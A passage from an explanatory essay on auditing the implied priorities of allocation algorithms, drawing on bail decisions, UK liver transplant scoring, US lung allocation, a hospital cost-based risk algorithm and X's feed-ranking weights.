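
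Errors that are random within each group can still bias a comparison between groups. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) studies data in which an AI model has labelled who received a treatment. If the mistakes are unrelated to the outcomes, the estimated effect equals the true effect multiplied by

$$1 - \text{FDR} - \text{FOR}$$

where FDR is the share of people labelled as treated who were not, and FOR is the share labelled as untreated who were. Suppose a treatment gives 5 months to patients in both groups, and both error rates are 10% in group A and 30% in group B. The estimated benefits will be 4 months and 2 months. If these are the marginal benefits, group B will appear to count twice as much as group A. Mistakes that do depend on the outcomes add a further bias. For example, if the model tends to miss treatments that went badly, the treatment will look better than it is.

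An auditor can often correct a poor measurement by following up a random sample of cases and measuring the outcome properly. But Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) show that existing corrections for badly measured outcomes can be unreliable when the decisions also change those outcomes, and they propose a method that handles both problems together. Correcting measurement error alone does not remove confounding. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to intensive care, comparing death rates could understate the benefit of that care even if every death is recorded accurately.

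### Pilots and lotteries

The best remedy is to assign the resource at random for a while. Björkegren and colleagues recommend a pilot with a representative sample of the population. If the treatment still works the same way after the allocation rule changes, an auditor can also reuse the estimates, as Björkegren and colleagues did with the 2003 score in Mexico.

The main limit is the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose the standard deviation of healthy life across patients is 12 months, and a trial has 4,000 patients, with 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated in each of two groups. The standard error of each group's benefit is about 0.54 months. If the trial finds benefits of 2 and 4 months, the estimated ratio of the weights is 2, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.6. The result is also an average for everyone in the trial, who may differ from the marginal patients.

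A hospital also can't ethically withhold a bed from someone who will clearly die without it. This is less of a concern if the experiment includes only patients near the cutoff, where the hospital is least certain whom to treat. The auditor can then also measure the treatment benefits that matter most for estimating the weights.

Ties allow an experiment that doesn't override the ranking. If a school scores applicants in whole points and 40 of them are tied for the last 10 places, it can draw lots. The winners and losers are then comparable, and all of them are marginal cases. The school must record who took part in the draw, because a list of admitted pupils would not distinguish the lottery winners from the rest. The draw must also be random. Software may instead break ties by time of application, and parents who apply early may differ from those who apply late.

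An operator can create more ties by rounding the scores. This does little harm if the scores are imprecise anyway, but some cases lose a place they would have received under the finer ranking.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

A fixed cutoff removes overlap, but it also creates a useful comparison, because patients who score 69 are nearly the same as patients who score 70. If a clinic treats everyone who scores 70 or higher, and patients at 70 average 14 months of healthy life while those at 69 average 12, then the treatment adds about 2 months at that point. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. There are rarely enough patients at a single score, so the analyst usually fits a line to the outcomes on each side of the cutoff and measures the jump between the two lines there.

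This design measures the benefit only at the cutoff, which is a serious limitation for most purposes. A clinic deciding whether to treat patients with a score of 40 learns very little from it. A value audit, however, needs the benefit at the cutoff, because the marginal benefits determine the ratio of the weights. If the jump is 2 months in group A and 4 months in group B, and the treatments cost the same, a month in group A counts twice as much as one in group B, however much the treatment helps patients with scores of 20 or 95.

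The comparison can fail if people know the cutoff and can influence the score. A doctor might add a symptom to a favoured patient's record to move them from 68 to 71, and the patients just above the cutoff would differ from those just below it. Björkegren and colleagues thought manipulation was negligible in the early Mexican programme but expect it to matter where the rule is public and people know how it works. The comparison also fails if something else changes at the same score. If patients at 70 also get an appointment with a specialist, the jump at the cutoff includes the benefit of the appointment.

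Many systems only advise a person, who may disregard the advice. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% for marginal cases. The results are consistent with judges feeling protected by the recommendation if a released defendant commits a violent offence.

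If crossing a cutoff changes only some decisions, the auditor has to divide the jump in the outcome by the jump in the treatment rate. For example, if crossing the cutoff raises the chance of treatment by 40 percentage points and average healthy life by 1 month, the benefit is 1/0.4 = 2.5 months for the patients whose treatment depended on the cutoff. The resulting weights describe the combined priorities of the staff and the software, and the auditor cannot separate the two.

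A single cutoff also gives only one set of marginal benefits for each group, which is enough to compare two groups on one outcome. If the clinic cares about both survival and pain, the auditor needs many groups with different mixes of benefits, or has to fix some of the weights in advance.

### Decision-makers who differ in leniency

When cases are assigned to decision-makers at random, an auditor can compare strict and lenient ones, as researchers have done with bail judges. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses these differences in a method called contraction, which compares a predictive model with human judges without estimating any missing outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, and a stricter judge with similar cases releases 70 out of 100. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 20 that the model rates as riskiest.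 The analyst then counts how many of the remaining 70 missed a hearing. If that number is lower than for the stricter judge's 70, the model did better at the same release rate.

Contraction cannot show what would have happened to the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. Arnold and colleagues accounted for such defendants by again extrapolating, this time from the trend across judges. The accuracy of this method depends on how close the most lenient judges come to releasing everyone.

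Economists use the term marginal treatment effect for the benefit to people who are on the border of being treated. Burgh and Melo (2026), in *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, define it as

$$\text{MTE}(x,e) = E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid X = x,\ \varepsilon = e]$$

Here $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are a person's outcomes with and without treatment, $X$ is the recorded information about them, and $\varepsilon$ is an unrecorded factor that makes treatment less likely. People receive treatment if $\varepsilon$ is below a threshold, so those at the threshold are the marginal cases. An auditor could put the marginal treatment effects for two groups directly into the ratio of weights.

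To estimate these effects, Burgh and Melo need an instrument, something that changes who gets treated but does not otherwise affect the outcome and is unrelated to $\varepsilon$. One of their applications uses how close people live to a college. This suits their purpose of designing better admission policies, but it would not suit an audit of a college's priorities, because who the marginal students are would depend partly on young people's own choices about whether to enrol, as well as on the college's. An auditor needs an instrument that changes the organisation's decisions, such as the random assignment of cases to judges.

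When a single program makes all the decisions, an auditor can't compare strict decision-makers with lenient ones, but the program's settings may vary. Two hospitals may use the same score with different cutoffs, or one hospital may lower its cutoff from 70 to 65 when it opens new beds. In the second case, the auditor can compare patients with scores of 65 to 69 before and after the change, provided nothing else about their care changed at the same time.

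### Bounds on the weights

When no remedy gives a reliable estimate, an auditor can still calculate the range in which the benefits must lie. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does this for cases where decision-makers see information that isn't in the record. To get a single figure instead, it assumes that there is overlap and that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded characteristics.

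Suppose a hospital treats every marginal patient in group A, and 70% survive. If we assume nothing else, their survival rate without treatment could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the benefit is between −30 and 70 percentage points. This range is too wide to give a useful weight. If medical evidence suggests that between 40% and 60% would have survived without treatment, the benefit is between 10 and 30 points. If the marginal benefit in group B is known to be 20 points, the ratio of A's weight to B's is between 20/30 and 20/10, or 0.67 and 2. The hospital favours group A only if more than half of the group's marginal patients would have survived without treatment, and doctors can discuss whether that is likely.

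A sensitivity analysis calculates how large an error would have to be to change the conclusion. In the clinic example, the ratio was at least 1.8, so equal weights would be possible only if the auditor had overstated the benefits in group B, relative to those in group A, by a factor of at least 1.8. If plausible errors are around 20%, the conclusion is fairly safe.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, uses bounds to distinguish unusual priorities from mistaken predictions. In a 2022 draft, Rambachan proves that making this distinction requires both an exclusion restriction, as in the value audit, and informative bounds on how detained defendants would have behaved. If every recorded characteristic may affect how much the judge cares about a case, or if the missing outcomes could take any value, then any pattern of decisions is consistent with a judge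 who predicts accurately.

With both, the analyst can calculate a range for the judge's cutoff. If the judge uses everything they know to release people whose risk is below the cutoff, then the cutoff must be at least as high as the misconduct rate in any group of released defendants, and no higher than the rate any group of detained defendants would have had if released. This holds even if the judge saw things in court that the record leaves out. The table gives an invented example for defendants of two races, assuming that race is the only characteristic that may affect the judge's priorities.

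| | Race 1 | Race 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest misconduct rate in any group of released defendants | 35% | 20% |
| Lowest upper bound for any group of detained defendants | 50% | 30% |
| Cost of a needless detention, relative to a release that leads to misconduct | 0.54 to 1.00 | 0.25 to 0.43 |

The last row is calculated from the odds at the cutoff. A judge who is indifferent at a risk of 35% accepts 35 cases of misconduct to avoid 65 needless detentions, so each needless detention counts 35/65, or 0.54, as much as a case of misconduct. If a case of misconduct counts the same for both races, a needless detention of someone of the first race counts between 1.26 and 4 times as much as one of someone of the second. This range is wide, but the decisions favour the first race throughout it.

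Now suppose the upper bound for the first race were 30% instead of 50%. The judge would be releasing some people with a 35% risk while detaining others whose risk is at most 30%, and no cutoff would produce both decisions. Rambachan calls this a systematic prediction mistake. Rambachan used the near-random assignment of cases in New York City to bound the missing outcomes, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made such mistakes. Their beliefs responded too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. An auditor who calculated implied weights for these judges would mistake prediction errors for priorities.

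In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues compared the decisions of New York judges with those of a machine-learning rule. Rambachan argues that their comparison requires stronger assumptions because it pools the judges, namely that judges have the same preferences and equally good private information, and that their preferences do not depend on the defendant's characteristics.

The 2022 draft also shows why the weights matter when deciding how to correct judges' mistakes. Automating only the decisions in which judges made systematic mistakes was never worse than the existing system in the worst case, and could improve outcomes by up to 20%. Automating all decisions could make outcomes up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight an analyst gives to detention relative to missed hearings.

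Some auditors may ask experts to estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment prevented anyone from observing whether they would have recovered. It evaluates these cases separately from those with a known outcome, because the experts' estimates are imperfect. In a value audit, the experts may share the beliefs behind the original decisions. If the doctors who made those decisions overestimated how much a bed helps patients like Anna, the doctors estimating the outcomes may well do the same. The resulting weights could then describe what the original doctors were trying to do but misrepresent whom their decisions favoured.

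An auditor who can afford to collect only some of the missing outcomes has to choose which ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) addresses this choice for tail risk, the average loss in the worst cases. It ranks possible follow-ups by how much each would narrow the bounds per unit of cost. For implied weights, the most useful follow-ups would usually be near the cutoff, in the group whose marginal benefit is least certain. Tracing 200 rejected applicants who just missed a place would probably narrow the bounds on the ratio more than tracing 2,000 who were never close.

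## What can the audit show about medical triage and organ allocation?

Organ allocation suits a value audit better than most medical decisions. A computer ranks the patients for each organ, the rules are public, and some rules include an estimate of how long each patient would live without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, has ranked most adults who need a liver in this way since March 2018, using a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score.

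### How the UK liver score works

Before 2018, a donated liver usually went to the transplant centre whose zone the donor was in, and the centre chose a patient by need. Now a computer scores the compatible patients across the country each time a liver becomes available. The score is the difference between two predictions:

$$\text{TBS} = M2 - M1$$

M2 is how long the patient would live, out of the next five years, with this particular liver. M1 is how long the same patient would live over that period on the waiting list without a transplant. The patient with the largest value of M2 minus M1 gets the first offer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 characteristics of the patient and 6 of the donor used in the calculation, including age, blood test results and the donor's cause of death.

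NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, explains how statisticians built the two models. M1 predicts death on the list or removal from it because the patient has become too ill. It is a Cox model, which starts from the survival of a typical patient and estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the risk. To allow for patients who leave the list by receiving a transplant, the statisticians used the same kind of weighting as Goudsmit and colleagues. For both M1 and M2, they built separate models for patients with and without liver cancer. They fitted the original M1 to 3,859 registrations without cancer but only 660 with it, and M2 to 3,484 transplants between 2006 and 2012.

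An auditor who accepts these predictions learns nothing from inverting the score. A patient with a predicted gain of 900 days always ranks above one with a predicted gain of 800, whoever they are, so the welfare weights are equal by construction. The audit is informative only if the auditor measures benefit differently, for example over a longer period or with more accurate predictions.

The auditor also needs to reproduce the rules that apply before the score. Some patients, such as those with sudden liver failure, come first regardless of benefit. A patient's weight must be within 20 kg of the donor's, and patients with some blood groups have priority for some livers. Suppose a patient who weighs 50 kg could gain more than anyone else from the liver of a donor who weighed 95 kg. The weight rule excludes this patient, and an auditor who did not know about it might conclude that the scheme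 undervalues small people.

One of these rules creates a small natural experiment. A random draw determines whether each liver that reaches the main adult list is offered to patients ranked by score (90% of the time) or to a separate list of patients with unusual complications, who are ranked by waiting time (10%). When a liver goes to the separate list, the patient with the highest score has to wait for another. Comparing these patients with those who got an immediate offer would show the effect of a delay, though the delay may often be too short to matter much.

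### Deaths on the waiting list

The developers simulated deaths and years of life with patients ranked by M1 alone, by M2 alone and by the difference between the two, then chose the difference. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues report that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that patients survived longer after joining the list.

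The later record is more mixed. The table shows what had happened to adult patients one year after they joined the list, based on figures from NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025). The remaining patients left the list for other reasons.

| Year of joining | Died or became too ill | Received a transplant | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 11% | 65% | 19% |
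| 2015/16 | 10% | 67% | 18% |
| 2016/17 | 11% | 71% | 14% |
| 2018/19 | 6% | 74% | 16% |
| 2019/20 | 8% | 70% | 19% |
| 2020/21 | 12% | 61% | 20% |
| 2021/22 | 9% | 59% | 27% |
| 2022/23 | 9% | 60% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 8% | 61% | 26% |

Except in the first year of the pandemic, fewer patients died or became too ill for a transplant than before the scheme, even though a smaller share received one in the later years. We would expect this if the livers were going to patients who could not wait. But the comparison cannot show that ranking by benefit caused the improvement, because the scheme also replaced regional lists with a national one.

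In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from national sharing, from better predictions of who would die soon, or from both. They point out that M2, the expected survival with a transplant, hardly affects the ranking. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so M2 is around 4.5 years for most groups. If it were exactly 4.5 years for everyone, the patient with the largest difference between expected survival with and without a transplant would always be the one expected to die soonest without one. An auditor could not then tell from the ranking whether the scheme was meant to add the most years of life or to put the sickest first, because both aims would produce the same order.

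### Five years or a lifetime?

The strongest complaint about the score is that it disadvantages younger patients. Researchers calculated it for 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, using some synthetic data. The older and younger patients were equally ill by the usual measures, but their predictions differed greatly. The table gives medians in days, out of a maximum of about 1,826.

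| | Aged 60 or older | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The younger patients score lower because M1 predicts that they will survive longer on the list. Many of them will also live for decades after a transplant, but M2 counts only the first five years. As a result, some older patients could expect an offer while their disease was still below the minimum severity for joining the list, whereas many younger patients could expect one only when they were severely ill.

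Suppose a liver transplant would give an older patient 2.5 extra years of life within the next five years and 10 over a lifetime, and would give a younger patient 1 extra year within the next five years and 25 over a lifetime. The scheme offers the liver to the older patient.

| Measure of benefit | Older patient gains | Younger patient gains | Weight on each of the older patient's years, relative to the younger patient's |
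|---|---|---|---|
| Next five years | 2.5 years | 1 year | at least 0.4 |
| Lifetime | 10 years | 25 years | at least 2.5 |

On the five-year measure, the decision is optimal even if a year of life for the older patient counts only half as much as a year for the younger one. On the lifetime measure, it is optimal only if the older patient's year counts at least 2.5 times as much. Both calculations are correct, and no further data about the allocation could show which to use, so the result of the audit depends on how the auditor measures benefit.

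An auditor can at least report where the conclusion changes. Suppose that after the first five years, the older patient gains another half a year of life per calendar year for 15 years, while the younger one gains 0.8 for 30 years. After ten years, both have gained 5 years. Equal weights justify putting the older patient first if the auditor counts fewer than ten years, but not if the auditor counts further ahead. In the Edinburgh figures, the median scores differ by 611 days, or about 1.7 years. If the typical younger patient's gain after the first five years exceeds the typical older patient's by more than that, equal weights per year of life would put the younger patient first.

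The longer measure fits the scheme's stated aim better. According to the official policy, the working group looked for a system with the fewest deaths on the list and the longest survival after registration, and that statement mentions no five-year limit. Narayanan and colleagues report that the developers chose five years because data for that period were readily available. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected that the limit would understate how much younger patients had to gain. But a lifetime measure would have to rely on older operations or on assumptions, since nobody can yet observe how long the recipients of recent transplants will live.

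Some people would also defend the current order without relying on the five-year limit. They may think a patient who will probably die within months has a stronger claim than one who can wait, even if the second patient would gain more years overall. On this view, the first patient's benefit counts for more, and the 2.5 shows how much more it would have to count in this example.

Reports vary on how far the scheme disadvantages younger patients. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*, based on a BBC report, says that younger patients wait 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. It also puts the current gap at over 200 days, without making clear why the two figures differ, and says that before the change 26- to 39-year-olds waited about 40 days longer than the over-60s. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial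 Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, no matter how ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. These figures refute the claim that no younger patient can get priority, but they give little information about how ill those 133 people had to become first, which an auditor needs to calculate a weight.

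Besides the length of the period, an auditor must choose whether to adjust life years for quality. Some health systems count quality-adjusted life years, in which a year in poor health counts for less than a year in full health. Suppose one patient would gain 10 years at a quality of 0.6 and another would gain 8 years in full health. The first gains more life years but fewer quality-adjusted life years (6 against 8). A rule that puts the first patient ahead is compatible with equal weights if benefit is measured in life years. If it is measured in quality-adjusted life years, the same rule implies that the first patient's weight is at least 1.33 times the second's. Narayanan and colleagues note that quality adjustment can give disabled people lower priority.

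### The cancer patients

Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) pointed out in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that the waiting-list model predicted longer survival for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise identical patients without it. Because longer predicted survival on the waiting list lowers a patient's score, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

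Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the error came from using separate models for patients with and without cancer. The patients in the cancer data may have been younger or healthier in other ways, so each model could fit its own patients even though comparing their predictions gave the wrong effect of cancer for a given person. An analyst can find this error by entering the same patient twice, once with cancer and once without, but not by reading either model's coefficients.

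This kind of mistake would look like a low welfare weight. Suppose a transplant would give a cancer patient 3.5 extra years of life, but the score predicts only 2.5 because it overestimates the patient's survival on the waiting list by one year. This patient then ties for the next liver with a patient without cancer, for whom the score correctly predicts 2.5 extra years. An auditor who uses the score's predictions will find equal weights, but one who uses the correct figures will find that each of the cancer patient's extra years counts only 2.5/3.5 = 0.71 times as much as the other patient's.

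Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's summary in the comments on Narayanan and colleagues' article, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. They also pointed out that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. Recurrence is a good reason to expect a smaller benefit from some transplants, and it belongs in M2. But it does not explain why a patient with cancer should live longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it.

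NHS Blood and Transplant had already changed the score by the time this exchange appeared. Its monitoring committee had noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers, and a working group set out to update the models. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a results paper with the same title and date as the methods paper, reports 14 simulations of how different versions would have allocated 559 livers among 1,194 registered patients. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list. The table shows four of the versions.

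| Version | Deaths or removals | Livers for which a cancer patient came first | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing score | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Newer data, earliest year as baseline | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| Newer data, latest year as baseline | 45 | 21% | 3,740 |
| Recommended score | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

The two middle rows differ only in which past year a new patient is assumed to resemble. The statisticians have to choose a year because the models allow survival to vary with the year in which a patient joined the list. The original score used the earliest year in the data. Switching to the latest year raised the share of livers for which a cancer patient came first from 3% to 21%. Few patients are still waiting after two years, so there is little data on survival from then on, and the result depends heavily on how the model estimates it. For the recommended version, the working group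 replaced this part of the model with a survival curve based on published medical studies.

The group's own priorities can also be inferred from its choice among the versions. It rejected the versions in which a cancer patient came first for less than 10% of livers because it thought they gave cancer patients too little priority, even though some of them had the most patient-years. The recommended version has 200 fewer patient-years than the existing score and puts a cancer patient first for 56 more livers. Taken literally, this means the group was willing to give up about 3.6 patient-years for each additional liver for which a cancer patient came first.

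That figure is only a rough guide. The group also had clinical doubts about the existing score's predictions, so it may not have believed that the 200 patient-years were real. The simulations measured patient-years using the waiting-list model from one of the new versions, yet that version achieved only 3,836, fewer than the existing score. This may be because giving a liver to one patient today changes who is still waiting tomorrow, but the result makes the totals harder to interpret as a sum of individual benefits.

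Correcting the priority of cancer patients shifted livers toward older patients, because cancer patients tend to be older. The share of registered patients aged 17 to 29 who received a liver fell from 51% in the actual allocation to 39% in the recommended simulation, while the share for patients in their sixties rose from 55% to 63%. The working group acknowledged this change and still recommended the new version. As with the 2003 score in Mexico, a revision meant for one group also changed the position of another.

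The updated estimates came into use in October 2022. In May 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant also removed hospital inpatient status from the score for patients without cancer. Neither change extended the five-year period, and the policy in force from October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score.

### What other organ scores count

American organ allocation scores reflect different ideas of who should come first. In *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reviewed 127 articles and found that the liver score, MELD, measures how urgently a patient needs a transplant. For the best fifth of donated kidneys, the system instead favours patients likely to live longest after the operation.

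Suppose one patient would live 1 year without a transplant and 5 with it, while another would live 3 years without it and 10 with it. A rule based on urgency puts the first patient ahead, and a rule based on survival after the operation puts the second ahead. The transplant would add 4 years for the first patient and 7 for the second, so the urgency rule is optimal only if each year for the first patient counts at least 1.75 times as much. The survival rule is optimal even if their years count equally. But if the second patient would live 8 years without a transplant, the operation would add only 2 years, and the survival rule would be optimal only if that patient's years counted for more.

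A correction to the liver score can also look like favouritism. Since 2023, the score has given women an extra 1.33 points because older versions underestimated how ill many women were. The score relies partly on blood creatinine, which tends to be lower in people with less muscle. An auditor who measured need with the old score would see women ranked above men who appeared equally ill, and would infer that the system gave women more weight. Much or all of that difference could disappear if the auditor used an accurate measure of need.

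### Testing the method against known weights

Lung allocation in the United States offers a partial check on whether implied weights are right, since its formulas are public. From 2005 to 2023, candidates had a Lung Allocation Score, which Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, give as

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{100\,(P - 2W + 730)}{1095}$$

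Here $P$ is the number of days a candidate can expect to live in the year after a transplant, and $W$ is the number of days they can expect to live in the next year without one. The other numbers only put the score on a scale from 0 to 100. The formula $P - W$ would rank candidates by how many days of life they can expect to gain from a transplant within a year. Doubling $W$ gives extra priority to people who are likely to die soon without a transplant.

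Suppose one candidate would live 50 days without a transplant and 250 with it, and another would live 100 days without it and 350 with it. The first gains 200 days and the second gains 250, but both have a score of 80.4. The score therefore gives each day gained by the first, more urgent candidate 250/200 = 1.25 times as much weight. An auditor who had only the two predictions for each candidate and the order of the candidates should be able to recover the factor of 2, and could then compare the result with the formula.

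In practice, the system first sorted candidates into 36 classes by distance from the donor, age and blood type, and used the score only to rank candidates within each class. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) inferred the weights implied by the whole system. They took 6,466 ranked lists for adult donors, each with about 400 candidates, and fitted the same kind of ranking model that Björkegren and colleagues used in Mexico. They wanted to show how a single score could replace the classes. Their analysis is not a full value audit, because the weights are on candidates' characteristics and not on how much candidates would benefit.

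Under the fitted weights, 25 points on the Lung Allocation Score count as much as about 143 nautical miles, and an identical rather than merely compatible blood type counts as much as 288 nautical miles. The scores built from these weights agreed closely with the real order. Their rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.80, which means roughly nine out of ten pairs of candidates came out in the same order.

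But these exchange rates describe trade-offs that were not in the real rules. Stewart and colleagues compare two candidates with the donor's blood type, one 200 miles away with a score of 50 and the other 251 miles away with a score of 90. The real system always put the first candidate ahead, because the nearest class ended at 250 miles. Under the fitted weights, the second comes out ahead, 2.85 to 1.61. Within 250 miles, distance did not matter. An extra mile therefore counted for nothing unless it crossed the boundary, in which case it outweighed any difference in medical need. The fitted exchange rate is a compromise between the two, and an auditor who knew only the fitted weights and the good correlation might not notice the difference from the real rules.

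Stewart and colleagues also call distance the most important factor, because it can change a candidate's score by up to 30.9 points, compared with 3.8 for medical priority. But a 30.9-point change requires a candidate to be more than 4,400 miles from the donor. The difference between being 100 and 200 miles away is only 0.7 points.

The Composite Allocation Score, which replaced this system in 2023, would be a better test because it actually adds up points. At its launch, candidates could receive up to 25 points for medical urgency, 25 for expected survival after the transplant, 25 for being a child or a former living donor, 15 for traits that make a match harder to find, and 10 for ease of transport. An auditor could estimate the weights from the ranked lists alone, then compare them with the published points. Stewart and colleagues came closest to such a test, but they used the old rules,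 two years before the new score existed.

The test would probably expose some errors. Shin and colleagues point out that a candidate who can expect to survive at least a year on the list gets less than a tenth of the urgency points, while one with a few days to live gets all of them. An auditor who assumed that points rise linearly with urgency would misjudge priorities at both ends. Organisations also sometimes place lungs outside the official order, so an auditor who inferred the weights from who received lungs could get different results from one who used the rankings.

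Even a perfect result would confirm only part of an audit, because the published points, like Stewart and colleagues' weights, apply to characteristics, not benefits. Published weights can also have unexpected effects. The first version of the new score disadvantaged candidates with blood type O, and the organisation that runs the system had to change the points for blood type.

### When need or cost stands in for benefit

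Organ scores are at least designed to predict survival, but many other medical systems rank patients by something easier to measure. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as support from nurses and additional appointments. This help was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

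Cost is a poor measure of need if some people get less care than others when they are ill. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cutoff for automatic identification for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the marginal patients in both groups were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

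If the programme's benefit were proportional to a patient's number of chronic conditions, the algorithm's choices would be optimal only if a unit of benefit to a white patient counted 4.8/3.8 = 1.26 times as much as a unit to a Black patient. But patients with more conditions don't necessarily benefit more. A patient with eight conditions might already see several specialists regularly, so the programme might prevent only 0.2 hospital stays a year. For a patient with four conditions and no regular doctor, it might prevent a whole stay. A hospital that enrols the sicker patient first is then weighting a prevented stay for that patient at least five times as heavily as one for the other patient.

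The true ratio could therefore be higher than 1.26 if Black patients had been missing out on basic care that the programme could arrange, because they might then gain more from it than their number of conditions suggests. It could be lower if they had more trouble getting to the extra appointments, because they might then gain less. Finding out would require an estimate of the programme's effect on each group. Obermeyer and colleagues' result is still strong evidence that the algorithm failed at its stated purpose of finding the patients with the greatest need.

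In an emergency department, the resource being allocated is usually time. Nearly everyone gets treated eventually, so the benefit of priority is the difference between being seen now and later. Suppose one patient has a 20% risk of death whether a doctor comes now or in an hour, while another's risk is 5% now and 9% in an hour. A program that sorts patients by risk of death puts the first patient ahead, even though waiting an hour wouldn't change that patient's risk. No positive weight on survival could justify this order, but a weight on relieving pain might, if the first patient is suffering more.

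Hospital records can also make patients who urgently need care look low-risk. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower risk of complications for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, but it existed because doctors sent those patients straight to intensive care. Researchers noticed the problem before any hospital used the model. If a hospital had used it to decide who could wait, an auditor with the same records might have made the same mistake and concluded that patients with asthma ranked low because they had little to gain from being seen quickly.

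## What can the audit show about feed ranking and content moderation?

A medical audit can usually start from a benefit that most people accept, such as survival, but an audit of social media has no such starting point. A feed allocates space on a reader's screen, and the operator ranks posts by how the reader will probably respond, which may have little to do with whether anyone is better off. Moderators also set priorities when they decide which posts to remove and which reports to check first.

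### How a feed scores a post

Large platforms typically predict how likely a reader is to take various actions on seeing a post, multiply each probability by a weight, and add up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,P(\text{the reader takes action } k)$$

Twitter, now X, published its ranking code in March 2023. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an analysis of the code. A report had a weight of −369, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. A reply therefore counted as much as 27 likes, and a report cancelled 738 likes or about 27 replies.

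These exchange rates apply to probabilities. If one post is 1 percentage point more likely than another to get a reply from this reader, the other must be 27 points more likely to get a like to compensate. The table compares two invented posts, using the 2023 weights and the ones X published in August 2026 (0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report).

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
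| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chance of a report | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.081 | 0.106 |
| Score with the August 2026 weights | 0.052 | 0.003 |

Post B, which starts arguments, ranks first under the 2023 weights but second by a wide margin under the 2026 weights, even though the reader and the predictions are the same.

### What X's later releases disclose

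In May 2026, X published new code that showed its ranking formula but not the weights given to each signal (helloai, *X just open sourced its algorithm*). X released the weights on 13 August (Slashdot, *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch). A marketing agency's post, *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), lists them in full. X has since changed some of them several times. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release, gives the figures for early December 2026.

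The table shows the weights, with their value in likes in brackets.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 (1) | 0.5 (1) | 0.708 (1) |
| Reply | 13.5 (27) | 5 (10) | not given |
| Reply to a mutual follow's post | not listed | 20 (40) | 20 (28) |
| Copying the link | not listed | 20 (40) | 20 (28) |
| "Not interested" | −74 (−148) | −43.2 (−86) | −55.72 (−79) |
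| Muting the author | not listed | −58.8 (−118) | −58.8 (−83) |
| Blocking the author | not listed | −31.2 (−62) | −31.2 (−44) |
| Report | −369 (−738) | −234 (−468) | −234 (−331) |

The 2023 figure for "not interested" is for negative feedback in general, so it isn't strictly comparable with the later ones.

Only relative weights affect the order of posts, so changes to them are easy to misread. Mick points out that the penalty for "not interested" has risen in steps from 43.2 to 55.72 since August. But the weight on a like has risen faster, from 0.5 to 0.708, so a predicted "not interested" now cancels 79 likes instead of 86. The penalty has increased relative to a report, whose weight hasn't changed.

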